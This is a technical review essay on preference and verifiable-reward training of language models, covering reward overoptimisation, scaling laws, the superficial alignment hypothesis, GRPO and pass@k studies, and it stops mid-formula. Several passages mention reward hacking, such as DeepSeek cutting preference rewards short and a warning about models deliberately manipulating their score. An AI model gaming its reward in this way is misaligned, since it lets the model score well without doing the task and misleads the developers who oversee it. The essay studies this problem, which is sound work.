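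Random noise in the reward model would not explain a fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, so true quality keeps rising, but on average by only half a point for each extra proxy point.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and training will then produce answers far longer than any labeller wanted. Repetition doesn't remove this error, just as it doesn't remove the mistakes of a labeller with a false belief.

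Larger reward models and more labels both helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early did. A language model five times larger began with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The gold model stood in for the labellers, so the results don't cover cases where labellers themselves choose badly. The researchers also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the score.

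### What more labels buy

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL distance that the developer allows, the improvement over the starting model is at most

σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread in quality among the starting model's answers and p is the fraction of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning behind it is simple. When quality follows a bell curve, the best of n random answers lies roughly σ√(2 ln n) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they cannot identify anything better than the best of those. The distance K sets a limit of the same form, because picking the best of n costs a distance of about ln n.

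Because of the logarithm, additional labels raise the data limit very little. With p set to 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million raises it by about 17%. Doubling it would take about 8 × 10²⁰ comparisons.

The theorem assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside the pair. That should be too pessimistic, since reward models are meant to generalise, but the experiments still fitted the rule well. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion weights to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models of three sizes on them. For the smallest, with error-free labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but even on that curve a hundredfold increase in data improves quality little. The trend also held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. No human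 labelled any of the pairs, and the tests selected or reweighted existing answers without training a language model.

### Judges that give reasons

Another way to improve the reward model is to have it reason before it gives a verdict. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text, and it can first write out its reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tried this on creative writing, where no automatic check exists. They trained a gold judge of 32 billion weights on stories ranked by Reddit votes, then used its verdicts to train smaller judges. They used the smaller judges to train story-writing models, with new pairs of stories at each step.

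On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges trained writers that the gold judge rated higher at their peak. When judge and writer each had 4 billion weights, the writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, and then fell to 501, while the writer trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. Partly trained reasoning judges sometimes made better trainers than finished ones that scored higher on the fixed set of stories.

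The comparison is imperfect. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The gold judge also gave verdicts without reasoning and might favour writers trained the same way. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the debate trials, which also measure accuracy on answers not optimised against the judge. Larger judges helped, including some larger than the writers they were training, so Raychev and colleagues give no reason to think that improving judges is futile.

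### Whether the ceiling can go

If the trouble begins when answers drift away from the reward model's training data, the natural response is to label the new answers and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies for k rounds of this, each covering an equal share of the total distance:

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

At a given distance, k rounds add βd ln k to the gain. Setting the slope to zero again shows that the peak moves to k times the original distance and the gain there is k times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would raise the best possible gain from 1.36 to 5.4. Taken literally, the formula puts no limit on the gain, because a developer could always add another round.

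The weak returns in the law of Aouad and colleagues don't rule this out, because their theorem applies only when the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, not when new pairs are chosen in response to what the model now writes. A weakness of the calculation for repeated rounds is that it assumes α and β never change. Each new reward model would have to score a stronger model's answers as reliably as the first one scored a weaker model's. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption, and they expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. If stronger models write answers that are harder to criticise, β should grow.

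Fresh labels also come from the same labellers, so they correct a reward model that has misread those people, but not the labellers' own mistakes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, arguing that models and judges trained in alternation often end up with the same blind spots. This claim is part of a hypothesis they offer to organise the literature, so it carries less weight than a measurement would. It does fit the case of the labeller with the false belief, whose model would stay at 43% through any number of rounds.

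The evidence so far therefore suggests that human judgement limits training, but that the limit can be raised. Giving judges full passages raised it a lot in the corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment, and debate raised it somewhat for people judging unfamiliar topics. Removing the limit would require judges whose mistakes no amount of optimisation could find, and no trial has come close to that. The strong path view requires judges to keep pace with the models indefinitely, and the falling success rates in the oversight games make that less likely.

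None of this supports the detour view. Best-of-n sampling shows the same rise and fall without changing any of the language model's weights, so the fault lies in the score. The reward model that produces the score is usually a transformer too, but its errors shrank steadily with more weights and more data in an unchanged architecture. Labels from someone given three minutes to read 5,000 tokens would also mislead a model of any architecture.

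## Does preference training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Better judges would help developers reward the right answers, but they wouldn't show what a model gains from the reward. Training might give the model a new ability, as the strong path view requires, or it might get the model to reliably use an ability it already had, which researchers call elicitation. Most of the evidence suggests elicitation, although the most famous result is not a measure of either effect.

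### Preferences and exam scores

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They were judging how well each answer served a customer's prompt, and about 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Their preference therefore doesn't show that human feedback improved the model as much as a hundredfold increase in size would.

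GPT-3 often failed on prompts like these even though it had the ability to answer them. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story prompts in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. In another, the prompt was a short program and a question about what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, although it did answer the question in about half of its attempts. InstructGPT's answer was not quite correct.

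Results were less favorable on tests with known answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, though the larger ones improved. RLHF also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drop that OpenAI called an alignment tax. Mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning made the drop smaller, but the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading tests.

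OpenAI made a more direct comparison for its next major model. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it gave scores on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, before and after RLHF. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Individual exams moved more:

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
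| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT, maths | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

These swings may mean little. The chemistry paper has 60 questions, so its gain amounts to seven more correct answers, which could be luck.

Multiple-choice questions also do not require a model to compose an answer, which is where RLHF should help most. OpenAI did not compare the models on the free-response sections because its way of sampling those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The exams are therefore good evidence that RLHF added little of the knowledge or problem-solving skill that multiple-choice questions test, but weak evidence about its effect on longer work.

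OpenAI had already offered an explanation for such results in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which says the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to reach with prompts. The company reasoned that the training used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. That small share makes large new abilities less likely, but it doesn't measure whether the model gained any, and a little well-chosen data can sometimes teach a model a lot.

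### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues generalized this explanation in their paper on the LIMA model. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it only which formats to use with people. Their main evidence was that a base model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples followed instructions well. Those examples had no preference labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about RLHF. But if 1,000 demonstrations are enough to produce good answers, other models probably didn't get the ability to produce them from preference training either.

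Lin and colleagues used no training. They gave a base model a prompt that explained the task and included a few examples, and the model followed instructions much as a tuned model would. The weights had not changed, so the prompt must have drawn on something already in them. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites findings that alignment mostly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens and of tokens that mark its style, which also fit the hypothesis. The first tokens can matter a great deal, since a reply that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

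Raghavendra and colleagues objected in 2024 that performance on many tasks keeps rising as the fine-tuning data grows, rather than leveling off after a small number of examples. Lambert raised a similar objection. It would be odd for a model to need so much data to show an ability it already had.

But continued improvement has two possible explanations. If a model's score on maths problems rises from 60% to 80% as its developer adds examples, the model might be learning new methods, or it might be becoming more consistent at methods it already used some of the time. The curve looks the same in both cases. The two sides also meant different things by "capabilities", which Zhou and colleagues had not defined.

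### Measuring what training must add

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that replaces the disputed words with a length. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that achieves that score:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

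A second version, C(T, δ given θ), lets the program use a model's weights θ without counting them towards its length. Subtracting the second from the first gives how much information about the task the model supplies. The hypothesis is then that many tasks have no short program without a pretrained model, but do have one when the program can use it.

For example, a program that solved school maths problems from scratch would have to parse English, plan the steps and do the sums, so it would presumably be very long. If a program of a few hundred bytes can solve them with a pretrained model available, it is too short to contain all that skill, so most of the skill must come from the model.

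No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits on the shortest length. They tried three kinds of program. The first gives the model a prompt. The second contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers any questions. The third contains a small set of extra weights to add to the network.

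The researchers used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes three bits, and a nearly certain token takes almost none, so only text that the model would not have predicted adds much to a program's compressed size. That size does not include standard Python libraries or the work of finding the program.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. The Python script takes up more than 2,000 of those bits, which leaves less than 300 bytes for information about the task. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

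A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image file, brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on the maths problems, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that reaching the highest possible score may take much more information. Raghavendra and colleagues could therefore be right that performance keeps improving with more data, and Zhou and colleagues could also be right that a small amount of data produces most of the improvement.

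### From megabytes to about a kilobyte

The same measure can show what post-training changes. Before pretraining, the best score any program could get from Olmo 3 7B on the maths problems was 1.1%. After pretraining it was 67.6%, but reaching that score took a program of about 625 kilobytes. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as avoiding commas, the pretrained model needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes scored little better on either test. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as less than a kilobyte, but by either figure the required length falls by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

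The drop looks even bigger for another model, SmolLM3. Its pretrained version needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best maths score. That is roughly the size of the model, which has 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program could hold a complete retrained copy. But the training set for that copy is only about 4 megabytes, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training should, in principle, reach the same score. The fall from megabytes to about a kilobyte is therefore the safer finding, because the gigabytes mostly reflect how the researchers stored the result.

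SmolLM3's maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and its IFEval score from 49.6% to 70.5%, so we also can't conclude that post-training only made existing scores easier to reach. Post-training may have taught the model something new, or the search may have missed better programs for the pretrained version. The developers also trained SmolLM3 on another 3.2 trillion tokens between pretraining and post-training, which could explain part of the gain.

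We also can't attribute the whole change to preference training, because post-training for these models included supervised fine-tuning and, for Olmo 3, RLVR. Both models had seen training data for the same two tests, which may explain some of the collapse in program length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran two more tests, on translation and logical relations between sentences, to separate out that effect.

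A more basic limit of the measure is that it counts information and ignores computation. The rules of Go take up very little space, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. A short program could contain the rules and the training procedure, run for a very long time, and produce an ability that no network had at the start. Low complexity therefore shows that the program needed little outside information, but not that the model could already do the task. The programs in these experiments were mostly prompts and brief fine-tuning runs, so long computation doesn't explain their success, but it would matter for long runs of reinforcement learning.

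### Knowing and answering

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested the hypothesis that post-training only changes how a model uses the information it already contains. If so, that information should be detectable in the base model's internal states even when its answers are wrong. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input, on six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and on their post-trained versions.

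One of the tests used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. Laubrock's figures can be converted to the chance that a model ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where guessing gives 50%. The base version of Apertus, an open model, scored about 27%, and the base version of OLMo 2 scored about 71%. Yet probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in both models. After supervised fine-tuning, both models' answers scored at least 99%.

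The base models may have been tracking whether the city and country belonged together while ignoring the word "not". This would explain why probes trained on plain statements misclassified negated ones in both base models, though Laubrock did not check the explanation answer by answer.

On another task, classifying German texts as written by a person or an AI, post-training lowered the models' accuracy in 14 of 18 comparisons. On summaries of textbook chapters, the chance that Gemma 3 12B ranked an AI text as more AI-like than a human one fell from about 88% to 68%. The models' answers were often near chance or below it, although the probes and even simple word counts could separate the two kinds of text.

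### Swapping parts between two versions of a model

A probe can show that a model's internal states contain information, but not that the model uses it. To test use, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into the other while it processed a prompt. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus scored about 62% and the fine-tuned version about 49%. When the fine-tuned model's states for the text were replaced with the base model's halfway through the network, it scored 47%. When its states for the question that followed the text were replaced instead, it scored 61%. By that depth, fine-tuning had changed how the model used the text to answer the question, but its states for the text still held enough information for it to score nearly as well as the base model.

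This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, but other results fit less well. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's states for a negated statement into the base model at layer 12 of 32 transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the network represented the statement. For the authorship task, the change also depended heavily on weights in the early layers, so fine-tuning did more than adjust the final output. That may be why Chen and colleagues, in an earlier study, could not get good maths results by retraining only a model's output layer. They concluded that reasoning needs more than superficial knowledge, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that other short programs did much better on the same problems.

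Laubrock considers the findings partial support for the hypothesis. The detailed swaps covered only two models for authorship and four for negation, and both tasks involve choosing between two options. The findings therefore provide little evidence about whether post-training can teach a model to write a proof or a large program.

In most models with checkpoints from successive stages of training, scores changed mainly during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns by imitation, whether they rose or fell. Preference training came later. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's score fell from about 47% to 36% during supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 37% after DPO and 38% after the final round of reinforcement learning. One exception was a version of OLMo 3, which got worse at judging chat messages only at the preference stage.

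Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 news texts correctly labeled by authorship. On separate newspaper articles, the resulting model ranked about 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 48% for a model trained on random labels. On chat messages, it ranked only about 34% correctly, compared with 44% for the model trained on random labels, because the features that identified AI-written news pointed the wrong way in chats. Probes trained inside the models found about as much information about authorship after this training as before, so the roughly two thousand labeled examples brought out an ability the model already had, but also led the model to misapply it to chats.

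### What elicitation means for each view

None of these studies found that preference training gave a model the new abilities that the strong path view predicts. The GPT-4 exam comparison is the closest to a direct test, and the average score barely changed after RLHF. It can't rule out that RLHF made a few very rare solutions common, because it gave each model one score, not thousands of attempts at hard problems. Overoptimisation prevents a developer from simply training harder against a fixed reward model, but a defender of the strong path view could argue that a far larger effort might still build new abilities, since OpenAI used under 2% as much computation on InstructGPT as on pretraining.

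Elicitation doesn't support the detour view either. After fine-tuning, Apertus handled the word "not" almost perfectly. Its architecture was the same as the base version's and only the weights had changed, but someone who had tested only the base version might have decided that transformers can't handle the word. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal states. Probes trained on plain statements had given the wrong verdict on negated ones, but after fine-tuning they gave the right verdict more often than not. This is evidence against the objection that fine-tuning merely covered up the fault. If anything, finding unused knowledge in a base model suggests that its architecture can do more than its answers show.

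Elicitation can still be important, because an ability that nobody can get a model to use has no practical value. A customer who wanted a story about a frog got nothing from GPT-3's latent ability to write one. Small improvements in reliability can also add up to a new ability. In the earlier example of a forty-step solution, elicitation makes each step reliable, which lets the model finish a solution it couldn't finish before.

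## What changes when the reward is a checked answer

Overoptimisation limits how long developers can usefully train a model with RLHF. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relaxes that limit, because a fluent wrong answer fails an automatic check and gets no reward. Developers can therefore train for much longer before a higher score stops reflecting better answers. If feedback training can add abilities to a language model, they are most likely to appear with RLVR.

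### Sixteen answers to one question

DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As Guo, Yang and colleagues describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 answers to each question, and software checks each one and gives it a reward. A format reward of equal weight encourages the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, but nothing scores the reasoning itself.

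GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the format reward. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes every token of the correct answers more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to A. If only one answer were correct, its A would be 3.87, because the formula gives more weight to rare successes. If all 16 were wrong, every reward would equal the average, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

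InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the reward from an unfinished answer, then compares the actual reward with that prediction. The second network is usually about as large as the language model, so replacing it with the average reward for a group of answers saves a lot of memory and computation.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The algorithm maximises the average of

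min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × KL

where clip keeps ρ within the stated range. If ε is 0.2, a correct answer earns no further credit once it is 20% more probable than before. DeepSeek used a far looser setting of 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the model it built after R1-Zero. It set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. With a one-point reward, the closed-form solution would allow such a β to multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the comparison is rough, but the penalty clearly hardly restrains the model. What limits training is whether a correct answer ever turns up among the 16.

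DeepSeek began R1-Zero's reinforcement learning directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, with no supervised fine-tuning first. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer and began to include checks, revisions and alternative methods that DeepSeek had not explicitly taught. Performance jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

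The base model had probably seen such methods before. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in the data included answers written by OpenAI's models, and they credit the result partly to potential that the pretrained model already had.

R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese and did poorly at writing. For R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and, at the end, rewards from a preference model. Scores before and after two of R1's training stages show that the two kinds of reward had different effects. The AlpacaEval and ArenaHard tests use a language model to judge which of two answers is better.

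| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning | 59.0 → 74.0 | 50.1 → 55.8 | 77.0 → 73.2 |
| Final stage, with preference rewards in its last 400 steps | 78.1 → 79.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

The final stage also included checked problems, and DeepSeek had produced its preference labels by prompting another of its models in ArenaHard's format, so the gain on ArenaHard comes partly from training for the test. Even so, the stage raised the preference scores by 17 and 25 points and the maths score by less than two. DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because it found that longer use may lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task.

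### RLHF continued, or replaced?

Many researchers treat RLVR as a variant of RLHF. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) puts the two in one framework and argues that they differ mainly in what the reward means, while the algorithm's structure stays the same. *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the online RLHF Book, similarly presents RLVR as RLHF with a scoring function in place of the reward model.

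In his comparison with AlphaGo, however, Karpathy thought reinforcement learning might achieve a breakthrough in language models if its rewards were objective, and he did not consider RLHF's rewards objective. He has since come to doubt the newer rewards too. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* quotes him calling reinforcement learning's reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game. He still expects this kind of training to grow substantially.

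The choice of description mostly affects what gets credit for R1-Zero's AIME score. R1-Zero's reward contained no human preferences, so the score is no evidence for the strong path view. It fits the weak path view well, since on that view language models should gain abilities as rewards improve.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Going from 15.6% to 77.9% doesn't show that R1-Zero gained an ability, since the base model might have been able to solve most of those problems occasionally. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

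pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of success per attempt on 90% of the problems and no chance on the rest. After RLVR, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems and no chance on the others.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 54% |
| 8 | 13% | 60% |
| 64 | 65% | 60% |
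| 256 | 89% | 60% |

The curves for the base and trained models cross at about 55 attempts. The trained model is better for getting a single answer, because it is thirty times as likely as the base model to give a correct one. But training has also left it unable to solve a third of the problems the base model could solve, and it solves no new ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings like this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after RLVR. On the maths benchmark Minerva, the base version of a 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. During one training run, accuracy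 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

They then looked for ways to prevent the loss. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 helped slightly, as did making the trained model's output more random, but the base model still did better at large k. A small KL penalty made coverage at 128 attempts much worse. By contrast, a 7-billion-weight model trained by distillation on R1's worked answers stayed well above its base model throughout the pass@k curve.

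Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve, which is fair for the runs they examined. They left open whether a model trained for much longer would surpass its base model, and said that better exploration or interaction over several turns might change the result.

### Problems just out of reach

ProRL, a programme of unusually long training runs, is a well-known counterexample. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that prolonged training can expand what a model can solve. But across a set of models that included ProRL's, Wu and colleagues counted more questions lost to training than gained.

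The matter is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what was in their pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models. These had 100 million weights and were trained on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. The researchers then applied GRPO with problems from different ranges of difficulty, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

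On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised accuracy on single attempts but never raised pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed even with 128 attempts. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were too easy or too far beyond the model produced no such gains on the longer problems.

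Zhang, Neubig and Yue infer from this that real expansion requires two conditions. Pretraining must have left the model room to improve on the task, and the training problems must lie at the edge of its competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They suggest that studies finding no expansion used ordinary maths and code, which pretraining already covers heavily.

The explanation is plausible, though pass@128 could hardly have risen on short problems because the base model's score was already nearly perfect. Lack of room for improvement also can't explain why the trained models in Yue, Chen and colleagues' study did worse than their base models at large k.

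In the same study, the researchers also examined what RLVR needs from pretraining by setting arithmetic the model knew in a new kind of story. When these stories were absent from pretraining or made up only 0.1% of it, reinforcement learning could not make the skill carry over. With simple examples making up just 1% of pretraining, the skill carried over even to problems with 20 operations.

### Reliable steps, longer chains

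Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested the idea that new abilities can come from making existing steps reliable. They invented symbolic systems that should not appear in any pretraining data, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with GRPO on 12,800 problems, all of them single-step, then tested them on problems that required two to five steps.

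If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising each step to 70% raises the chain to about 17%. In the experiment, success on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some problems that the models had almost never solved became solvable in a few attempts.

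Wang, Li and colleagues describe the first state as practical incapacity, but five steps are too few to show this. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, so it would often have passed an ordinary pass@128 test already. The argument is much stronger for long chains, such as the earlier forty-step example.

They also found losses, including on some single steps. GRPO raises the average reward over all problems, which does not prevent the model from losing a skill that few problems use. This could explain the crossings. Training pushes the chance of success towards certainty on some problems and towards zero on others, so the model solves more problems when it has one attempt at each but fewer when it has two hundred.

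A few outside solutions can help a model learn to solve harder problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve, applied GRPO, and repeated the procedure twice. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, pass@256 on three sets of maths problems rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

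This is a poor test of RLVR alone because the model also learned from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already shown that learning from a stronger model's solutions expands coverage. The small number of examples needed is still interesting. GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all 16 attempts fail, but one correct attempt is enough to provide it. The teacher's solutions may have done little more than help the model produce that one correct attempt.

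### A word here and there

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked more closely at what RLVR changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained using GRPO. Training raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then let the base model write the answers, but ran both models at every step and used the trained model's token wherever the two predicted different ones. Only about 4% of tokens were replaced, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and just making the base model start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later replacements, so the positions of those replacements mattered.

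A borrowed token can change everything the base model writes after it. Responses from the combined system averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own. So the small share of changed tokens doesn't mean that training had a small effect.

The combined system also kept more variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. At least some of the coverage that RLVR removes could therefore be kept without giving up its higher accuracy. The comparison favors the combined system in one respect, because that system runs two models for every token.

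Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested whether RLVR simply makes a model's likely answers likelier. They produced that effect without training by sampling from the base model with its probabilities raised to the fourth power. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, this improved accuracy by 2 to 4 points in three models, far less than RLVR did, and on AIME it brought no consistent improvement. RLVR must therefore be making some answers likelier for a reason other than how probable they already were, as expected if the reward depends on whether an answer is correct.

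Du, Tang and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an even smaller model, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal numbers into features people can interpret. Training made small changes, concentrated in the later layers. The features it strengthened mostly concerned presentation, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around a formula. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

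When the researchers artificially strengthened these features in the untrained model, its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. That score required both a correct answer and the right wrapper around it. Under a more lenient grader that ignored the wrapper, strengthening the features and training the model both produced much less improvement. So the short training run had mostly taught the model to present answers in a form the stricter grader could read. Training for another 2,000 steps did more, raising accuracy under the lenient grader from 30.0% to 40.8%.

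Du and colleagues also took 29 school maths problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards, then gave the base version 64 attempts at each. It solved all 29. But it already had a 23.5% chance of success on a single attempt, so the result shows what RLVR does for moderately easy problems and provides very little evidence about hard ones.

Both studies fit the view that training draws out abilities a model already has, which is how the superficial alignment hypothesis explains earlier kinds of training. But they tested only small models on mathematics, and longer training brought further gains, so we should be cautious about extending their results to runs as large as R1-Zero's.

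### How far to trust pass@k

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts and about 64% in 1,024. Lucky guesses could therefore make a base model look capable, and they probably help it more than they help the trained model, whose answers vary less.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning to check whether the base model had guessed its correct answers. They found at least one valid solution for five of the six hardest AIME problems it solved, leaving aside an ambiguous case, and for 24 of the 25 hardest school maths problems. Guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the base model's successes, although six problems is a very small sample. The crossings in programming are also reassuring, because code that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess.

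Contamination is harder to rule out. If a benchmark problem or a similar one appeared in the pretraining text, the base model might recall the solution in one of its many attempts without being able to work it out. Du and colleagues cite a finding that even spurious rewards, which don't track correctness, improved accuracy by drawing out what the model had learned in pretraining. Invented tasks avoid this problem, and both studies that used them found some expansion. But pretraining also leaves plenty of room for improvement on invented tasks, which is one of the conditions under which expansion is supposed to occur.

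The choice of k also matters. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared models at up to 16 attempts and found that three with 7 to 9 billion weights kept a clear lead over their base versions, while the lead of a model with 1.5 billion weights narrowed. The paper suggests that the larger models acquired new reasoning patterns. But the trained model in the worked example above also has a huge lead at 16 attempts, all of it from elicitation. With a large enough k, even random typing would eventually produce the solution. Yue and colleagues defend 128 to 1,024 as realistic, which is reasonable where a program can pick out the correct answer, but a person with 64 different proofs and no way to check them has gained very little.

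None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion weights, and most used models with fewer than 10 billion. Developers now build far larger models and train them with much more reinforcement learning. The studies establish that RLVR often elicits existing abilities, sometimes loses them, and can add new ones under favourable conditions. Researchers do not yet know how much of a leading model's skill RLVR elicited and how much it added.

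### One bit for a whole answer

Karpathy, the philosopher Toby Ord and Schulman and colleagues have all pointed out how little information one reward carries. A pass or fail verdict on an answer that has a chance p of being correct provides, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

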